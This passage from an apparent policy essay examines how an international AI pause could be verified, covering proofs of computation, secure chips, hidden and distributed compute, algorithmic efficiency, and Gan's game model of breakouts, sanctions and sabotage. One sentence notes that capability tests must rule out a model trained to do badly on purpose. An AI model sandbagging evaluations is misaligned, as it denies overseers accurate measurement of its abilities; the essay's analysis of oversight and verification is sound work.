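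Song's proposal, FlashProve-Next, leaves the original model unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of the actual calculation, allowing for rounding. If half the work were false, five random checks would catch it 97% of the time. FlashProve-Next uses 315 because a public formula chooses the pieces, and a cheater could keep trying until the formula chose only honest ones. Song allows for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. If an outside verifier supplied the random numbers, 153 checks would give a somewhat weaker guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could still skip just under half the work and pass. Reducing that to 10% would take 2,073 checks and roughly 6.6 times as much computation for proving. The system is at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

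None of these proofs would show what else a data centre was doing. Song states that a valid proof shows the provider has a correct record of the calculation but doesn't identify the chips that performed it. A developer could provide a valid proof for every answer it gave to customers and still use its spare chips for a forbidden training run. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, cryptographic proof is strong evidence for the first claim but almost none for the third.

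It may still arrive sooner than the other methods, because developers want it for their own reasons. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes proving which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Outside testers could confirm that the public was using the model they had tested, and a developer could detect tampering by its own staff.

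### Chips that report on themselves

In principle, a chip could produce the evidence itself, since it has the most direct access to its own computations. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work with "secure boot", a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced a model or which model produced an answer. If the owner could neither delete certificates nor stop the chip from making them, the certificates would cover all three claims at known sites.

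Another feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program is using it. A verifier could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

These features protect chips against outside attackers, but under a treaty they would have to withstand the chip's owner, who might have a government's resources and years of physical access. Their record against much weaker attackers is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four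 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could avoid some of these problems, because their security processor is separate from the AI chip. Engineers could keep this processor simple, publish its design and let both sides inspect it. They might also be able to add versions of it to existing chips. Early versions of the proposal relied mainly on a sealed server that blocked forbidden work, while more recent ones make more use of network taps.

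Such hardware can enforce a rule through a licence that expires. The chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed permission, which the verifier issues only after seeing satisfactory evidence about recent work. This lets the verifier shut down a rival's computers, so proposals usually require several parties to approve any enforcement. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder version in which the prover's own machines issue the licences and the verifier can see each one but can't refuse it.

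Breaking any of these protections would take people as well as equipment, because someone has to find the weakness, open the servers or alter the design at the factory. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to run alongside the technical checks. Large AI projects typically employ hundreds of people, many of whom could notice something wrong, and inspectors could start talking to them long before the new hardware was ready. A small, carefully watched team could still keep a secret, and the number of potential witnesses will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

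### Inference-only rules and limits on training

How well these checks work depends on what the agreement allows. It might restrict some data centres to inference, as Plan A probably would during its initial pause, or it might allow training up to a limit, which is much harder to verify.

| Method | Under an inference-only rule | Under a limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Confirm that a declared model produced the answers | Confirm each stage of a model's training and how much compute it used |
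| Fingerprinting traffic | Stop any new model from leaving | Let permitted models leave and stop others |
| Measuring current | Look for anything unlike inference | Estimate the total amount of work |
| Cryptographic proof | Prove a sample of answers | Prove a sample of training steps, for which FlashProve and Sable were not designed |

Under an inference-only rule, the permitted models don't change, so the verifier can approve a short list of them and treat any sign of training as a violation. Kimpson tested this situation.

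The verifier can also limit what stays inside the data centre. Training is useless to the prover unless the altered weights survive somewhere, and Amodo's memory-wipe test is meant to erase them. In the basic form of such a test, the verifier sends a chip enough random data to fill its memory and then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory that returns 79 gigabytes correctly has room for at most one gigabyte of anything else. The operator then reloads the approved model. The wipe would have to cover every chip and disk at the site at about the same time, or the prover could move the hidden weights elsewhere.

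Once some training is legal, current measurements are much less informative, because a permitted run and a forbidden one may look the same from outside. The verifier instead has to add up operations and trace each model back to its beginning. Two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations are each below a limit of 10²⁶, but if the second starts from the weights the first produced, the finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶. The verifier would need an unbroken series of snapshots and would have to re-run random stretches of the training between them. Even then, Baker and colleagues warn that a prover may be able to construct snapshots that pass the test without doing the training it claims. Researchers are still working on ways to detect this.

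Proving an entire training run cryptographically is infeasible for now. If proving a run took 72 times as much compute as the training itself, a 100-day run would take almost 20 years to prove on the same chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest detecting undeclared work by comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done. Hidden work would make the declared jobs look unusually slow or seem to use too much electricity. But nobody can predict exactly how efficiently a cluster will run, so some hidden work could go unnoticed, and the possible amount grows with the number of chips. If the verifier could account for the work only to within 10%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the equivalent of 10,000, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is well below a limit of 10²⁶. With a million declared chips, the same 10% could hide 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more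 than three times the limit.

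## What a compute claim can miss

Even if inspectors confirmed that every declared data centre in a country had kept to a limit on training, a rival could still have reason to worry, because it mainly wants to know how capable the country's AI is. Undeclared chips could be running elsewhere, or a developer could have split a large run among sites too small to inspect. Better methods could also have produced a more capable model from the same compute, in which case the claim would be true but not very reassuring.

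### Hidden machines

Inspectors can search for secret data centres or track chips from the factories. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable because they all come from a narrow supply chain. A covert data centre may be hard to detect, and better ways of linking distant sites will let many small ones work as one. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also exchange signals with servers around the world, using the delay to estimate how far away each chip is, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

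Chips sold before an agreement are harder to track. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. The investigation shows that some chips get past export controls, but also that smugglers and their customers leave records. They may not always do so, and Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that investigators who rely on formal records could miss smuggled chips that have none.

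Analysts can also estimate a country's total compute from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The first adds up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western cloud services, and comes to about 2.7 million. The second, which involves a lot of guesswork, works out how much compute China's AI workloads need and comes to about 2.8 million. Component supplies also limit how much a country could make in secret. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

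Satellite images can help estimate the computing power of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch combined the images with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about which chips were available. It judged that one building was running because the images showed cars parked outside and colours smeared by the movement of cooling fans. But construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony, so Epoch was measuring a site that was already public knowledge.

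A secret site's electricity use would make it hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machine of March 2025 drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have governments combine power monitoring with supply records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects.

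These methods would still miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's designers expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. What the other 1.5% could do depends on whether the percentage refers to one country's chips or the whole world's. The table uses the earlier speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, ChinaTalk's lower estimate for China, and world figures from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

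| Chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's estimated stock | 40,500 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.5% of the world's stock in late 2025 | 235,500 | 8.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest data centre in late 2025 | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

A government that held all the world's missing chips could carry out a run almost as large as the biggest data centre of 2025 could. China's share alone would be enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁶. That share is also smaller than the 100,000-chip difference between ChinaTalk's two estimates, so nobody could find it by comparing national totals.

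Plan A's designers nevertheless think a covert project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. This is partly because declared compute keeps growing in their plan. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a hidden stock of chips that began at four-fifths the size of the largest site and didn't grow would be only one-fifth the size of the largest site after 14 months.

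The same chips would matter much more under an agreement that stopped progress at declared sites. Scher and colleagues propose banning all training above 10²⁴ operations, which is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Running together, 40,500 hidden chips would pass that limit in 17 hours.

A government that has hidden no chips may also have trouble proving it. Barnett points out that some AI chips are probably in military data centres that no state wants foreigners to enter, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A rival would then have to estimate how much compute a closed military site contains.

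### Scattered machines

Chips are easier to hide in many small groups than in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways of training a model on scattered chips. A large company can link its own data centres, or many participants can pool their machines over the internet with nobody in overall control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates the company version with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Inspectors would have little trouble finding sites that large, but small sites connected over the internet would be harder to find.

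In ordinary training, the chips share their corrections to the model's weights after every batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years. Developers reduce this communication by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the combined changes. One method allows up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by up to 500-fold. Rounding the numbers that sites send can cut it further.

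By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gave the same ratio in July 2026. It also reported Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret.

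The compute used in decentralised training runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale but doubts that decentralised developers will collect enough chips this decade. At its peak, the protein simulation network Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

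That doubt concerns startups and volunteers, but a government could buy specialised chips and place them in groups too small to require registration under an agreement. The draft agreement sets the threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the usual speed, 18 groups of this size could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

Scattering wastes some of the work, though. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. Extending that trend, which nobody has tested at large scale, gives the following numbers of 16-chip sites:

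| Model to match | Sites if nothing is lost | Sites allowing for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One trained centrally with 10²⁴ operations | 18 | 36 |
| One trained centrally with 10²⁶ operations | 1,800 | 11,000 |

Small violations of the draft agreement would be much easier to hide than a serious attempt to reach the frontier. Thirty-six small rooms would be very hard to find, but 11,000 would need about $5.6 billion worth of chips and a large number of technicians, any of whom might reveal the violation.

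The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind the draft, has since tried to make scattering harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends the registration rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because a cheater could otherwise choose chips with more memory for the same computing speed. In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. MIRI expects a network of tens of thousands of sites to be exposed by whistleblowers or by inspectors who find evidence linking one site to the others.

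Inspectors could also make declared chips less useful for scattered training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates needed for training. Inspectors would then have to check the wiring of every group and make sure nobody changed it.

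Some critics think this kind of control will eventually fail. A developer could scatter a training run across several cloud companies and keep each part below the reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering rules, and warns that if methods for scattering training keep improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs within a decade. Cloud companies could find split runs by comparing their customers' records, but they would have to share much more information about them.

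### Progress that needs less compute

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even a threefold annual drop would seriously weaken a fixed limit on compute.

Suppose instead that the required compute halves only once a year, that a dangerous capability needs 8 × 10²⁶ operations today, and that an agreement limits training to 10²⁶.

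| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 100 days | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 231,000 | No |
| 3 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Just |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 | Yes |
| 10 | 7.8 × 10²³ | 230 | Yes |

If the compute needed for a capability halves each year, a limit of L operations stops working after log₂(K/L) years, where K is the number of operations the capability needs today. Here K is eight times L, so the limit lasts three years. It would last 23 months if the required compute fell threefold each year, and about six months if it fell 60-fold. After that, a developer could reach the capability even if every declared run stayed below the limit. An agreement that restricted large experiments would probably slow research, so the historical rates may be too high, but nobody knows by how much.

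As the requirement falls, hidden and scattered chips also become more dangerous. After ten years in this example, 15 unregistered sites with 16 chips each would be enough, before allowing for the loss from scattering. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

Developers also improve models after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a common method for this later stage, a model makes many attempts at a problem and developers adjust its weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes most of the computing time and can be done well on scattered machines. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project involving more than 800 machines, in which inference used four times as much compute as training. A verifier who saw only the inference machines would have trouble telling that they were helping to build a new model. Scher and Thiergart focus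 on initial training but accept that later agreements may have to cover these other stages.

A finished model can also become more capable by working longer on each problem. If it is good enough to do AI research, it can help find better algorithms without a large training run, and Barnett notes that a few GPUs may be enough to run it. Once such a model exists, its owner can't prove that every copy is gone, because the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte. A government that promised to stop training would still have the models it had already trained.

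Developers can therefore keep finding ways to improve AI while training runs are delayed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the resulting store of unused improvements a "software overhang". Lifland, one of Plan A's designers, fears that progress would jump when training was allowed again, and that rivals might steal the improvements in the meantime.

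Suppose two governments stop all large training runs for three years while their researchers continue to double the efficiency of training each year. With the same compute, the first run after the pause will be as effective as a run with eight times as much compute before it. If the researchers had worked at a quarter of the speed, it would be as effective as a run with only about 1.7 times as much. In the first case, nobody deploys a more capable model for three years, but much of the postponed progress then arrives at once.

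An overhang also makes breaking the agreement more attractive. T in the earlier games rises each year, because a government that starts training first can use all the advances its researchers have accumulated. Inspections that deterred cheating in the first year might not deter it in the third.

### What the remedies add to the burden of checking

The simplest remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues' draft allows the parties to change its thresholds. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in about six and a half years if the compute needed for a given capability halved annually, but in 13 months if it fell 60-fold each year. Three H100s could reach the lower limit in 100 days, so inspectors would have to monitor universities and small companies as well as AI developers. Eventually, Barnett warns, a single consumer chip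 might be enough to train a dangerous model. The parties would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, although each would have a reason to hide its best ones.

Lifland prefers to slow the research itself by capping the share of compute that developers can spend on it, for example at 10%. The cap works to the extent that researchers need large experiments to find improvements. It would do little to slow work on ideas that researchers can test on a few chips.

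Developers would regularly report how much compute they used for AI research, for safety research and for serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. This is harder than checking the size of a training run, because auditors have to know what each piece of work is for. If they wrongly accepted 5% of a company's total compute as safety research, the company could use 15% of its compute for AI research under a 10% cap. Auditors would also have to watch for companies doing research through their own customer products or a competitor's. Lifland stresses that a company with hidden chips could evade almost any of these rules, so enforcing them would still require a complete inventory of chips.

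Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. To enforce this ban, inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as computers. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. This is practical while few people can advance the frontier and others would notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. It would become much less practical if researchers moved to countries outside the agreement, or if AI systems could do the research. Proving that a government has no secret research programme raises the same problem as inspecting military data centres, because inspectors would need access to classified work.

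Plan A's rule that companies publish their algorithms would ease suspicion between governments, but a covert project could use those algorithms. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could still use it without the other finding out. A third proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years. Under that approach, verification would again depend mostly on counting chips.

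Capability tests come closest to measuring what a rival wants to know. A test could reveal that a model trained within the compute limit was unexpectedly good at AI research, which a record of the compute could not. Lifland considers such measurements highly desirable under any plan for pacing AI. According to Scher and Thiergart, the verifier would have to establish that the model tested is the one in use, that neither side can steal the other's secrets during the test, and that the test measures what it is supposed to. Secure hardware may help with the first two. The third depends on a science of evaluation that was still in its early stages when they wrote. The verifier would also have to rule out that the developer had trained the model to do badly on purpose. It would have to repeat the tests after each significant change to a model, and it could test only the models it knew about.

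## Whether a violation would be found and answered in time

Discovering a secret training run helps the other country only if it still has time to react. The response window is the time that country has to find a breakout and answer it before the violator gains from it. If a secret programme needs nine months to catch up with the other country, finding it in month eight may save the agreement, but finding it in month ten is too late to protect that country's lead. The earlier prisoner's dilemma gave a threshold of a one-in-three chance of catching a breakout in time, but it didn't specify how much time there is or what the checking would cost.

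*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds both to a prisoner's dilemma between two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the main timings from the AI Futures Project's rough judgements and chose illustrative values for the payoffs and costs, with no evidence to base them on. The resulting dates are useful for seeing which inputs matter and by how much, but they are not forecasts.

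### Two countries in a pause

In Gan's scenario, one country leads another by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower has fewer ideas left to pick up as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to catch up. This is the response window for a breakout by the follower at the start of the pause. Gan simply assumes the same window for a breakout by the leader.

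Each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe in which a country loses both is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the usual letters, the payoffs are:

- both pause: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- break out unanswered: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
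- both race: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- wait while the other advances: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

### What deterrence costs

Suppose inspectors find evidence of a secret programme at random moments, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find nothing during a window of w months is e^(−mw), so the chance that they catch the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who escapes gets T, and one whose rival restarts in time gets R. Cheating does not pay if

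e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))

Gan calls ξ the temptation to break out. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. That percentage is the earlier threshold q* in another form. It is low because a cheater who escapes gains only 0.7 over the pause, while one who is caught in time loses 1.5.

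But if a government tried a breakout anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence at this level depends on governments weighing the odds as the model assumes. A leader who cared more about control, or who thought the inspectors were incompetent, might go ahead and would probably succeed. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take ln(10)/12, or 0.192, findings a month, six times as many.

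Governments also have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each country η for each unit of m, and Gan sets η at 27. A country will sign only if the pause, after paying for monitoring, is worth at least as much as an open race, so m can be no more than

(C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556

At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would catch 49% of breakouts. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. With these payoffs, the pause is still worthwhile for the two governments if they monitor enough to make cheating unattractive, but not if they monitor enough to make it likely to fail.

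An agreement is possible only if deterrence requires no more monitoring than both countries will pay for. The window must therefore be at least ηξ/(C − R), which is 6.89 months in this example.

### Why the window shrinks

Neither country's AI becomes more capable during the pause, so the visible gap stays the same. But Gan assumes that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months. Because of diminishing returns, their research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and needs less time to catch up.

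| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The agreement has what Gan calls a clock. It holds only until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would prefer an open race, valued at 1.0, to the burden of the inspections required.

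A fixed deadline for inspectors to find a breakout would therefore go out of date. A one-year deadline would be just short enough for a breakout that started on the agreement's first day. But one that started in month 12 would succeed after 8.61 months, so inspectors who found it after ten months would meet the deadline but be too late.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
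|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| AI would take 36 months, not 18, to go from automating coding to surpassing human scientists | 19.1 |

Each month that a government spends preparing to restart shortens the agreement by about four months, almost regardless of how fast AI was progressing before the pause.

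Gan's pause lasts 36 months. The entry for half-price monitoring stops at 31.8 months because a follower that broke out later would still be catching up when the leader restarted on schedule. The same reasoning supports a shorter pause. In the main example, a follower that broke out at month 18.9 would need another 6.89 months to catch up, so a pause of up to about 26 months could end before the agreement failed, if shortening it left the payoffs unchanged. A shorter pause might also give up little safety. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a full-speed race, 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. Those figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country's programme also runs to completion, the risk is 79% with a 24-month pause and 99% in a race.

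Plan A's pause is much longer, at five years. It would need far cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, a larger gain from cooperation or slower growth in compute. A reader of a Forethought essay on Plan A asked whether slowing compute production made sense, given the uncertainty about how quickly a defector could gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's model it clearly does, because the window stops shrinking if neither country's compute grows. But Gan assumes that capability research stops during the pause, so no software overhang builds up. If research continued and an overhang did build up, the window could still shrink.

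### Closer rivals and safer pauses

The follower in the main example has far less compute than the leader and depends on the leader's ideas. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's price no agreement would be possible. If the price were halved, the necessary window would fall to 3.45 months, so an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

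If the two countries are equally capable, a breakout puts the cheater ahead at once. How long an agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Using Gan's figure, no agreement is possible if six months of full-speed progress is enough. If it takes nine months, an agreement holds until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4.

In the earlier examples of an unequal race, the leader had time to respond to cheating but little reason to sign, whereas near equals have more reason to sign and less time to catch each other. Chip controls that held the follower back would allow more time to respond, but they could also make the follower less interested in the deal. If an open race would give the leader 55% of the control instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and find cheating more tempting, and the agreement would hold only until month 10.8,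 or month 2.9 if the leader would get 60%. Gan treats these effects separately and does not calculate which would be larger.

The agreement could also last longer if it required both countries to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulations, this requirement cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The necessary window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement holds until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. That could easily happen, because auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, as they would under Lifland's cap.

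### Whether the injured country would restart

All of this assumes that a government restarts its programme when it learns that the other has cheated. In the main example it does, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. If a race looked more dangerous, the threat of restarting would at first deter cheating more effectively, since the cheater would have more to lose. With a 50% risk of catastrophe in a race instead of 40%, the agreement would hold until about month 28. But once the risk passed 53%, the government that had been cheated would rather wait than race. The game would become chicken, and no amount of monitoring would deter the cheater, because it would have nothing to fear from being found out.

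Gan's simulations put the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80%, well past that point. When Gan uses the simulated risks in the game, the threat to restart isn't believable for the first 6.1 months. By then, safety research during the pause has made a race survivable enough to be worth joining, and the agreement holds until month 10.4. The agreement also does poorly in a much milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk. The threat is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that both countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

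Deterrence by restarting is a problem for advocates of a pause who think a race would almost certainly end in extinction, because a government that agreed with them would have no reason to join a race, even against a cheater. But that government may not need to threaten a restart. In the example, a country that advances alone runs a 20% risk. If that risk were above 34%, breaking out would be worth less than pausing, and the two countries would be in an assurance game. Deterrence by restarting fails only when both governments think that it is fairly safe for one country to advance alone but not for two to race.

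A timely restart may also achieve less than Gan assumes, and a late restart may achieve more. In the game, a restart within the window fully restores the open race, and a later one achieves nothing. In Gan's simulation of the technology, a follower that advanced secretly through the whole 36-month pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to attack or make a threat, before the leader passed it again.

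### Sanctions and sabotage

Governments could also punish a cheater with sanctions or by destroying infrastructure, options considered in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal from MIRI.

Governments can impose sanctions even after a breakout has succeeded, so sanctions don't depend on the response window in the same way. If inspectors were certain to find a breakout eventually, a penalty of just over 0.7 would cancel the cheater's gain in Gan's example, however late it came. If sanctions worked only within the window and inspectors caught 32% of breakouts, the penalty would have to be 2.2, as severe as the loss from an open race. But a country with a decisive lead in AI may be able to ignore sanctions or threaten the governments that impose them. Late sanctions would therefore work best against breakouts that gained the least, and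 Iklé's doubts about whether governments keep up the pressure would also apply to them.

Sabotage is a harsher response and needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a major power that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would disable the rival's project before it was finished. It might begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. They think the expectation of sabotage will deter states from bidding for dominance, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They present it as a description of how states are likely to behave, not a call for attacks.

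A threat to attack could be believable when a threat to restart is not, because an attack removes one racer instead of adding another. Suppose an attack either restores the pause, worth 2.5 in Gan's example, or starts a war as bad as a catastrophe, worth 0. The injured government would prefer attacking to waiting if the attack had more than a 24% chance of restoring the pause, and to an open race if that chance was above 40%.

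Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest treating fully automated AI research as the line that a rival must not cross. They cite projections that such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to intervene. They also note that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to move underground easily. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that automated research might advance faster than that, or might arrive so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. Waiting to intervene until automated research is under way also leaves almost no margin for error.

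MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. A developer can return to the last good copy of a damaged model, and the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises described in the same essay, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. A state that expected to dominate the world would be unlikely to give up because of a delay.

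A delay could be more useful to countries that already have an agreement. If restarting takes two months, Gan's agreement holds only until month 10.9. Sabotage that set the secret programme back by two months would restore the original month 18.9. It could not extend the agreement beyond that, because the injured country has to find a programme before it can sabotage it.

Sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also sees no obvious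 threshold for attacking, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

Better defences against cyberattacks and covert sabotage could leave rivals with only missiles to stop an AI project, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider dangerously unstable. Security would therefore have to stay within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says projects would have to be secure enough to keep their technology from criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage them.

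Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that governments that could not see what a rival was doing might attack even sooner. They want rivals to discuss where the lines are, escalate in steps and eventually accept inspections, and they think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to do so. MIRI finds this circular, because a government can't threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can tell when that happens, and it needs the inspections to tell. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which governments can observe more easily.

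An agreement on compute would solve much of this problem. Inspectors would already be in place, and an undeclared data centre is a clearer violation than a model that seems too capable. But a government that feared sabotage would have reason to protect itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr favours a similar approach and suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the industry, which would make them harder to attack but also harder to inspect.

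### False findings

In Gan's model, every finding is true and both governments know it. Real inspectors would check alarms, such as those from current sensors, before accusing anyone, but they would still make some mistakes.

Suppose the governments restarted after every finding, and there was a one-in-eight chance that a false finding would start a race, whether or not anyone was cheating. Each country's gain from the pause would fall by an eighth, from 1.5 to 1.31, and so would the amount it was willing to spend on monitoring. The necessary window would rise from 6.89 to 7.87 months, and the agreement would hold until about month 14.8 instead of 18.9. A one-month delay in restarting would shorten it by the same amount. If inspectors could eliminate false findings by taking a month to confirm each one, the agreement would therefore last about as long as it would with the false findings,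 but the two countries would avoid racing by accident.

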